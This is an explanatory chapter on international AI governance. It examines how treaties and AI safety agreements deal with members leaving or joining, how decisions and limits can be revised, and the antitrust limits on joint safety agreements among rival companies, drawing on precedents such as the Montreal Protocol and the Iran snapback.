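North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, then left in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Japan and South Korea, which had good reason to feel threatened, stayed in the treaty and did not build nuclear weapons. Their military alliances with the United States made this restraint less dangerous.

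The United Nations Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear test with sanctions. The sanctions did not bring North Korea back into the treaty, but the other members could impose them without giving up their own restraint. Developers in an AI agreement have nothing like an American security guarantee to offset a rival's advantage.

Canada announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, under which it had promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions were well above that target, and the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding limits under the treaty. No other country left, and the remaining countries' targets did not change through the end of 2012.

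When the Kyoto Protocol's first emissions targets expired, Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but accepted no new binding targets. Canada's departure probably didn't cause this, since Japan had announced its position a year earlier. Still, members that find a rule too expensive can let it expire instead of leaving, so a count of departures can understate how much a regime has weakened.

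### Exits and refusals in AI

AI bodies have lost members too, but none of those bodies had an enforceable safety rule. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that major American technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies and civil society groups together to write guidance. Baidu joined in 2018 and was its only Chinese company when it left in 2020. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned a few months later, complaining that the Partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved.

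Neither departure broke the Partnership, whose members could still publish guidance. But it became less representative when it lost Baidu, a link between American and Chinese developers, and Access Now, a critic.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a shared safety regime. It describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

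The other large developers did not withdraw their signatures in response to the refusals. The most likely reason is that Meta and xAI gained little by refusing, because the AI Act applies to every developer that sells in the EU, whether or not it has signed the code. Meta must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and so must xAI for transparency and copyright. By contrast, a developer that refuses to join a voluntary pact not backed by law avoids the obligation altogether.

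A company that refuses one agreement may still sign others. Meta and xAI signed the safety accord with the White House in September 2026. That accord is also voluntary, so signing it is weak evidence of how either company would respond to a binding limit that slowed it down while its rivals carried on.

### Giving members a reason to stay

A *minimum-participation clause* keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough members have joined. In the example of ten developers, a minimum of four solves the problem of starting, because no developer has to restrain itself before three others have joined. A body could also keep applying the clause after the agreement takes effect, so that the rule lapses if membership falls below the minimum.

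Raising the minimum to all ten developers would deter departures only if the other nine were slow to replace the agreement. Any departure would suspend the whole agreement, so nobody would gain by leaving while it stayed suspended, but the nine would immediately want to adopt a new one without the leaver. If payoffs are yearly and members look ten years ahead, the clause would deter a departure only if the nine needed more than about two years and nine months to agree again. Nobody would hold back during that time, which would be a serious risk if the danger is catastrophic.

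A minimum membership requirement also gives power to the last members needed to meet it. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it had 55 members, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, the others could not reach the 55% emissions threshold without Russia, which used its position to bargain before it ratified in 2004. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to join would let either country stop it from taking effect, but a treaty that did not require them might achieve very little.

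In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose such a treaty and say it would be effective only if both countries joined. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and members would have to pause development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. In their review, they identify three possible incentives for joining: joint research, sharing the benefits of AI, and limits on trade with outsiders. They consider the last two the most promising.

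Trade limits work best when most large markets take part. In one plan that Scholefield and colleagues review, an international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly bans its members from trading chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with outsiders. Every country eventually joined, although cheap substitutes and money for poorer countries also helped.

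The ten-developer example shows why early membership matters so much. A group of ten could discourage a departure that might start a collapse in a group of eight. Suppose each member gains an extra 0.3 from trade with every other member, as long as all members hold back. With ten members, trade is worth 2.7 to each, more than the 2.5 a member could gain by leaving, so all ten stay. With eight, no outsider wants to join, and each member gains by leaving. The group then shrinks to three.

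The threat of trade restrictions also works only if the remaining members are willing to give up trade with the leaver. Giving it up is easier when the leaver is a small market than when it makes chips or models that everyone else depends on. If the United States left an AI agreement, many members would find it very costly to stop buying American AI products. They might also worry that restrictions would push the leaver to develop its own suppliers, making the threat ineffective.

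Benefit sharing avoids some of these problems because members gain something instead of losing trade. Countries that cannot build advanced AI might accept inspections in return for access to it. Scholefield and colleagues note that leading countries might also like the arrangement, since it could increase their share of the world market. Benefit sharing would do less to keep a leading developer in the regime, because that developer would supply most of the benefits.

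How members get access to advanced models also affects whether they stay. A country that has received a copy of a model can keep it after leaving, while one that uses the model through a data centre elsewhere loses access when it leaves. Remote access therefore gives members a stronger reason to stay, and it means fewer countries hold copies of dangerous models. Members might still hesitate to depend on a service that a rival government could switch off over a dispute unrelated to safety.

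## What happens to decisions already made, and how can they be revised?

When a government leaves a treaty, the treaty normally stays in force for everyone else. The departing government may still owe money or information, and a new member may want to reopen decisions made before it joined. International law has default rules for both situations, but a body that limits AI development would need more than these.

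### What a leaver still owes

Most of the default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. A government may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a government generally may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In either case, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

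A government that leaves a treaty no longer has to carry it out, but it must still meet obligations that arose before it left. If one of the nine governments in the testing body left without paying its last laboratory bill of a million dollars, it would still owe the money, but it would not have to keep testing new models. For a safety regime, this preserves the less important obligation, since the other eight could manage without the money more easily than without the tests.

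Some obligations last for years after a member leaves. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019, but six years later its police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant, over killings that took place while the country was still a member. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026 that it would leave the court. According to TASS's *Tajikistan officially informs UN of decision to withdraw from ICC* (2026), its exit takes effect one year after that notice, and until then it has the same duties as any other member.

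Leaving one treaty doesn't cancel duties that come from other treaties or from customary law. Russia's foreign ministry relied on this principle in November 2026 when it explained the country's exit from the European convention on preventing torture. The ministry said Russia was not giving up its other international obligations in that field, according to Vedomosti's *МИД объяснил последствия выхода РФ из конвенции по пыткам* (2026). But the convention's main contribution was a committee that visits prisons, and a government that leaves no longer has to let the committee in. A country that left an AI agreement might likewise keep a general duty to prevent harm but no longer have to admit inspectors who could check whether it did.

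Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty also does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. WAICO needs three ratifications to start, but under this default it could continue with two.

### What a newcomer inherits

A government that joins a treaty after an amendment has taken effect joins the amended version, unless it expresses a different intention. Existing members don't have to accept an amendment unless the treaty requires it. If some of them refuse, the new member deals with them under the old text and with everyone else under the amended one.

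This works for many subjects but badly for a limit on AI. Suppose seven governments have agreed that no training run may use more than 100 units of computing power, and five of them accept an amendment that lowers the limit to 80. An eighth government then joins. It is bound to the five by the limit of 80 and to the other two by the limit of 100. Any training run above 80 would break its obligation to the five, so it has to keep to 80, while the two that refused the amendment may still use up to 100.

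Decisions by an organisation's council are different from amendments. A newcomer that accepts the founding treaty normally accepts the council's powers and the decisions already in force. It can try to negotiate exceptions before it joins, while the members want something from it, but afterwards it can only use its vote to seek changes.

These rules don't cover a pact among companies, because the Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements between states. A company that leaves the Frontier Model Forum has whatever duties its contract with the Forum created. A government that withdrew its signature from the Paris Call would break a political promise but probably not the law.

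### Entry and exit terms in AI agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty takes effect a few months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU as having ratified on 15 May 2026, with no date of entry into force beside it.

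The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). A country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, and every existing party must consent to the invitation. Newcomers must accept the whole text, apart from an exception for federal states whose regions control some of the subject matter. Leaving is much easier, since a party may give notice at any time and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. A government that gave notice on 10 November would be out on 1 March.

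An amendment to the treaty needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, which represents all the Council of Europe's member states, and then acceptance by every party, so any single party can block it. European governments that never ratified the treaty can vote on the Committee, but Canada and Japan, which have signed it, cannot. The Committee could therefore block an amendment that every party wanted.

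Any change to the treaty's main text needs every party's agreement, but each party can revise alone the part that matters most to AI developers, which is its declaration of how it will deal with risks from private companies. It can either apply the treaty's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act. A party may change its declaration at any time, though it must still address the risks in some way.

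Under the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its merger with the OECD's AI work, the Plenary takes all its decisions by consensus, including those on new members, either at a meeting or in writing. Any member may propose a review of the working methods. The note doesn't set terms for leaving, but a country could presumably stop taking part, since GPAI's decisions don't bind it. A non-OECD member that left would stop paying its annual fee, initially set at €20,000, while an OECD country that left would still help fund GPAI through the OECD's core budget.

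Russia's foreign ministry has published WAICO's founding agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement in November, and Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry must now notify China, which keeps the official record of members. Russia's acceptance and China's ratification make two of the three approvals the agreement needs. Klerk.ru says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and the date more likely refers to the decree. The Vienna defaults would apply to any point about exit or amendment that the agreement leaves open.

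The most demanding exit terms are in a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until it is safe to do so. Members would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The agreement would have no end date. A government could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition MIRI borrowed from nuclear arms treaties.

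During those twelve months, the departing government would have to help inspectors confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. In practice it would hand over its large clusters of chips or make them unusable. The coalition could also act against a former member if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

This would fill the gap in the Vienna rules, under which a government's duty of restraint ends on the day it leaves. But a government determined to leave has little reason to give up its chips first, and those with the most chips have the least reason. Such terms might also discourage them from joining. MIRI's draft would work only if the remaining coalition were strong enough to enforce it, in which case few governments would try to leave.

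### Seven members and a limit

Legal terms settle who has to obey a decision, but not whether it should stay in force when its supporters leave. Suppose seven governments vote five to two to limit the size of training runs, under a rule that adopting or repealing a limit requires the votes of two-thirds of all members.

| Membership | For and against the limit | Votes needed | Could they adopt it now? | Could they repeal it now? |
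|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | 5–2 | 5 | Yes | No |
| One supporter leaves | 4–2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Two supporters leave | 3–2 | 4 | No | No |
| Two supporters leave, one new supporter joins | 4–2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Two supporters leave, four new opponents join | 3–6 | 6 | No | Yes |

After one departure, the limit still has enough support. After two, three votes out of five are no longer enough to adopt it, but its two opponents can't repeal it either. Since neither side has the four votes it needs, the outcome depends on the default. The three supporters win if the limit stays in force until it is repealed, and the two opponents win if it needs fresh approval.

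Two members may well leave at once. Zuccari (2026), an international lawyer at Sapienza University in Rome, describes African states' practice of "collective withdrawal" from treaties, partly in protest against what they see as legal imperialism. The default matters most when members leave together, so a body needs to plan for that as well as for single departures.

### Five ways to handle the departures

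Suppose both supporters announce in month 6 that they are leaving, and that they can go at once unless the body has a notice period.

**The limit stands until repealed.** The remaining five members have to keep the limit unless two of its three supporters change their minds. Developers in these countries can plan around a rule that won't lapse when one member resigns. But the two governments that left benefit from the others' restraint without sharing it. A newcomer that dislikes the limit also has very little influence, because it would take four such newcomers to repeal it. Newcomers might fairly object that the two governments whose votes carried the limit no longer have to follow it.

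**Every change of membership triggers a new vote.** The limit gets three votes in favour and two against, one short of the number it needs, and ends in month 6. Supporters that foresee this might stay to save it, much as the prospect of collapse kept the group of four developers together. The procedure also has perverse effects. If one of the two opponents then left as well, the limit could pass again by three votes to one, so an opponent that wants to defeat it has to stay. If only one supporter had left, opponents could have ended the limit by recruiting one new member, because the vote would then have been four to three, again one short.

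The wording of the question also matters. If three votes out of five are too few to pass a motion, a three-to-two split defeats both "Shall the limit continue?" and "Shall the limit end?", so the limit ends under the first wording and stays under the second. A body also needs a way to review several membership changes together. WAICO gained eight signatories in two days in July 2026, and voting after each one would have meant eight votes on every standing decision.

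**The limit has an expiry date.** If the members set it to expire after two years, it lasts until month 24, and the three supporters have 18 months to win over one opponent or find one new supporter. Newcomers know when they'll get a say. But a member whose vote is needed for renewal can demand something in return. EU governments have to renew their sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous vote, and in March 2025 Hungary agreed only after the others removed several people from the list. In December 2025, the EU changed the legal basis for its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets so that the freeze would no longer depend on these renewals.

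An expiry date can also force members to fix something they would otherwise leave alone. GPAI's agreement with the OECD to host its secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to agree on a replacement and extended the existing agreement by six months. A working group then proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024 and approved its terms on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out. Ministers had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval. The deadline led to a decision, but a body could hardly review a safety limit properly in two days.

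**The limit continues during a notice period.** With twelve months' notice, all seven governments keep the limit until month 18. This is the only one of the five procedures that restrains the leavers even temporarily, and it gives both sides time to negotiate. But the split is still three to two in month 18, so the body needs another rule for what happens next. It should also suspend the leavers' votes during the notice period, because the leavers could otherwise help tighten a limit that will soon apply only to their competitors.

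An AI body's rules should make clear that a member that suspends its notice of withdrawal must serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it argued that it had to wait only one more day, because it had served the rest of its three months' notice in 1993 before suspending it.

**The terms change automatically.** Members write a formula in advance, so nobody has to vote when the membership changes, and newcomers know the terms before they join. Suppose the seven members share a cap of 70 units of computing power, ten each, and two leave and use 20 each. A formula that keeps the worldwide total at 70 leaves 30 units for the remaining five, or six each. A formula that lets the remaining members match the leavers gives them 20 each, which doubles the worldwide total to 140. So an automatic rule either shrinks the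 remaining members' shares or gives up the limit when it is most needed.

| Procedure | Safety | Fairness to newcomers | Effect on leaving | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands until repealed | Limit continues for five | Four opponents must join to repeal it | Leavers still benefit from the limit | None |
| Automatic new vote | Limit ends in month 6 | They vote soon after they join | Supporters may stay to save the limit | A vote after every change |
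| Expiry date | Limit ends in month 24 unless renewed | They vote by a known date | Members can threaten to leave before renewal | None until the deadline |
| Notice period | Limit continues for seven until month 18 | Depends on the next step | Leaving is slower | Twelve months |
| Automatic terms | Depends on the formula | They know the terms in advance | Leavers can shift the burden to others | None |

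For a limit that guards against a severe danger, the most sensible combination is probably a notice period followed by a rule that the limit stands until repealed. The body could also set a date on which it must review the limit, but the limit would stay in force if the vote was inconclusive. Expiry dates are better for budgets and work programmes, where a lapse does less harm. This judgement rests on a worked example and on precedents from other fields, because no AI body has tried these procedures on a binding limit.

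### A higher bar for loosening than for tightening

The gap in the seven-member case exists because adopting the limit and repealing it both take a two-thirds majority. If a simple majority could tighten a limit but loosening it took two-thirds, the default would no longer matter after the two departures. The three remaining supporters could readopt a lapsed limit by three votes to two, and the two opponents couldn't repeal one still in force. The gap would return only if one more supporter changed sides.

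The objection is that a mistaken limit, such as one based on a faulty test, becomes harder to remove. To see how much this matters, suppose each of seven members independently has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a limit is sound, and votes accordingly.

| Votes needed to remove the limit | Chance of removing a mistaken limit | Chance of removing a sound limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 87% | 13% |
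| 5 of 7 | 65% | 3% |
| 6 of 7 | 33% | 0.4% |

Requiring five votes instead of four to drop a limit makes the body much less likely to drop a sound one, but it also leaves about a third of mistaken limits in place. If a limit is as likely to be mistaken as sound, requiring five votes is worthwhile only when dropping a sound limit does more than 2⅓ times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. That condition is easy to meet for a limit that guards against a possible catastrophe, but not for a rule on the format of test reports, where four votes should be enough.

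Requiring six votes is harder to defend, because it prevents very few more wrong removals than requiring five and leaves many more mistakes in place. The calculation's assumption that members vote on the merits also makes high thresholds look better than they are. A government whose companies profit from a limit may vote to keep it even when the evidence has changed. A body could allow for this by requiring only a simple majority to remove a limit when an independent scientific panel finds that the original reason for it no longer holds.

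### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals lets its members change the limits on any chemical it already covers without amending the treaty. Members base these changes, called *adjustments*, on reviews of the science, technology and costs that expert panels carry out at least every four years.

Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, an adjustment passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special terms and a majority of the other countries. It takes effect six months after the official notification and binds every member, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

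In the seven-member case, the double majority could change the result. Suppose three of the seven governments are home to the leading AI developers, and both opponents are among these three. The limit fails because it has only one of the three votes in that group, despite having five of seven overall. This rule protects the governments that would bear most of the burden and makes the body less likely to adopt a limit that its most important members then abandon, but it also lets two governments block a limit that the other five support.

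The ozone treaty's most useful feature for AI is its division between main duties and technical limits. An AI treaty could oblige members to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and let them adjust that threshold every year because it goes out of date as training methods become more efficient. A newcomer would accept both the duty and the procedure for adjusting the threshold. But the ozone treaty's members could agree on adjustments by consensus, without outvoting anyone, because substitutes became cheaper and the science pointed mostly in one direction. Governments are less likely to agree on how dangerous a new AI model is.

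Members can also change what a treaty requires by reinterpreting it. For example, they could read a limit on "training" to include or exclude fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. At the World Trade Organization, three-quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation, but they may not use it to avoid the rules on amendment, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). An AI body that made adjustments easy would need a similar safeguard, or a temporary majority could rewrite the main duties by presenting the changes as technical details.

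### Bringing back a suspended rule

The nuclear agreement with Iran shows how much a default can achieve. In July 2015, the United Nations Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. The United States and its allies feared that if Iran broke its promises, Russia or China would veto any attempt to reimpose them.

The negotiators solved this by reversing what the Council had to vote on, in a procedure known as *snapback*. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, whether because of a veto or for any other reason, the old sanctions returned, so no member could use its veto to stop them.

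Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China disputed that the procedure was valid. Iran soon declared that a recent arrangement for inspections no longer applied, so the threat may have been more useful than the sanctions. The three governments also had to act before the procedure expired in October 2025, whether or not the timing was good.

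The United States left the agreement in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members replied that a state that had left could not use a participant's rights, and the sanctions stayed lifted. An AI agreement should state which rights end when a member leaves.

In the seven-member case, the remaining five might suspend their limit for a year while they try to bring the two leavers back. If prolonging the suspension took four votes, any two members could restore the limit by withholding their support. That would make supporters of the limit more willing to try a suspension. But members might restore the limit on weak evidence, so the body might require a finding by independent inspectors first.

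### A simulated committee that revises its own text

Researchers have started to test revision procedures for AI in simulations. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) studied how the public could help write and revise an AI model's "constitution", the written values and rules that developers train it to follow. They propose that when people continue to disagree in good faith about a provision, the committee in charge would mark it as contested and print a minority version beside the main one, so that the alternative is ready if opinion shifts.

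The simulation has 1,000 citizens, some of whom act in bad faith. Its committee has 50 seats, shared between developers and randomly chosen citizens. In each of 100 rounds, citizens submit 20 new proposals and challenge some existing provisions, but the committee can handle only 20 items. Honest members correctly judge whether a proposal is harmful 85% of the time, while members acting in bad faith vote the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal needs half the votes to pass. Every ten rounds, the committee reviews all provisions marked as contested and removes the mark from any that it thinks people no longer really disagree about.

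Beltoft and colleagues considered a run successful if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text were harmless. When developers held half the seats and bad-faith citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith. That limit rose to 80% when the bad-faith citizens only flooded the committee with false challenges. The researchers then varied the developers' share of the seats, with bad-faith citizens divided between the two tactics.

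| Developers' share of seats | Typical share of harmless provisions when at least 75% of citizens act in bad faith |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

This argument for giving developers most of the seats is weaker than it first appears, because the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, so adding developers adds honest votes. With the simulation's voting probabilities, 22 bad-faith members out of 50 are enough to pass a harmful proposal more often than not, because honest members also make mistakes. If those 22 were developers with a commercial interest in a weak text, a committee with 75% developers would be at risk of passing such a proposal even if every citizen were honest. The researchers acknowledge that a large developer majority would reduce the citizens' real power.

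The simulation also doesn't test what happens when members join or leave, since each run draws its committee once and keeps it to the end. The committee can't repeal provisions. Its reviews change only whether a provision counts as contested, so a harmful provision stays in the text permanently. A fifth of the newly settled provisions also become immune to further challenge. The results depend on probabilities that the researchers chose, and no real committee has tried the process.

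The workload finding is probably the most useful one for a governance body. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run, and 23% of the harmless proposals had not made it into the text. Across the runs with false challenges, the queue averaged 2,737 items. A body that reopened its decisions after every change of membership could develop a similar backlog, especially if members could join or leave just to trigger reviews.

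### When rival companies may not decide together

Governments can choose freely among these procedures, but companies can't, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they bring benefits that consumers share, the restrictions are necessary for those benefits, and enough competition remains. If seven AI companies voted to cap their training runs or delay their next models, a court could see this as an agreement among competitors to limit output.

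An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. An American engineers' association used to forbid its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because an association may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could point out that they would be restricting a dangerous activity rather than prices, but they would have to persuade a court that the restriction increased competition in some way or didn't seriously harm it.

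Regulators have looked at whether an agreement improves products or holds back improvements. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.)

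This distinction affects how companies can loosen a shared safety rule. If five developers drop a joint eight-week testing requirement and each decides how long to test, they restore competition. If they agree that nobody will test for more than four weeks, they are doing much the same as the carmakers did. A company body should therefore set minimum standards and leave every member free to exceed them.

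Changes of membership create legal risks. An agreement that covers more of the market is more useful for safety, but regulators will also examine it more closely. If the members refuse to admit a rival or cut off a former member's access to computing power, that company may complain of a boycott. Some of the penalties that would best discourage a company from leaving are therefore the hardest to defend in court. Even a meeting to revise a limit can be a problem if members discuss when they plan to release their next models.

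Companies have some options. They can write shared testing methods, and an independent organisation can collect their confidential plans and publish only what the others need to know. Each company can then decide alone whether to delay a model. In the United States, companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, or ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. If a government imposes the limit by law, the companies don't have to agree among themselves, but they lose the power to decide when to lift it.
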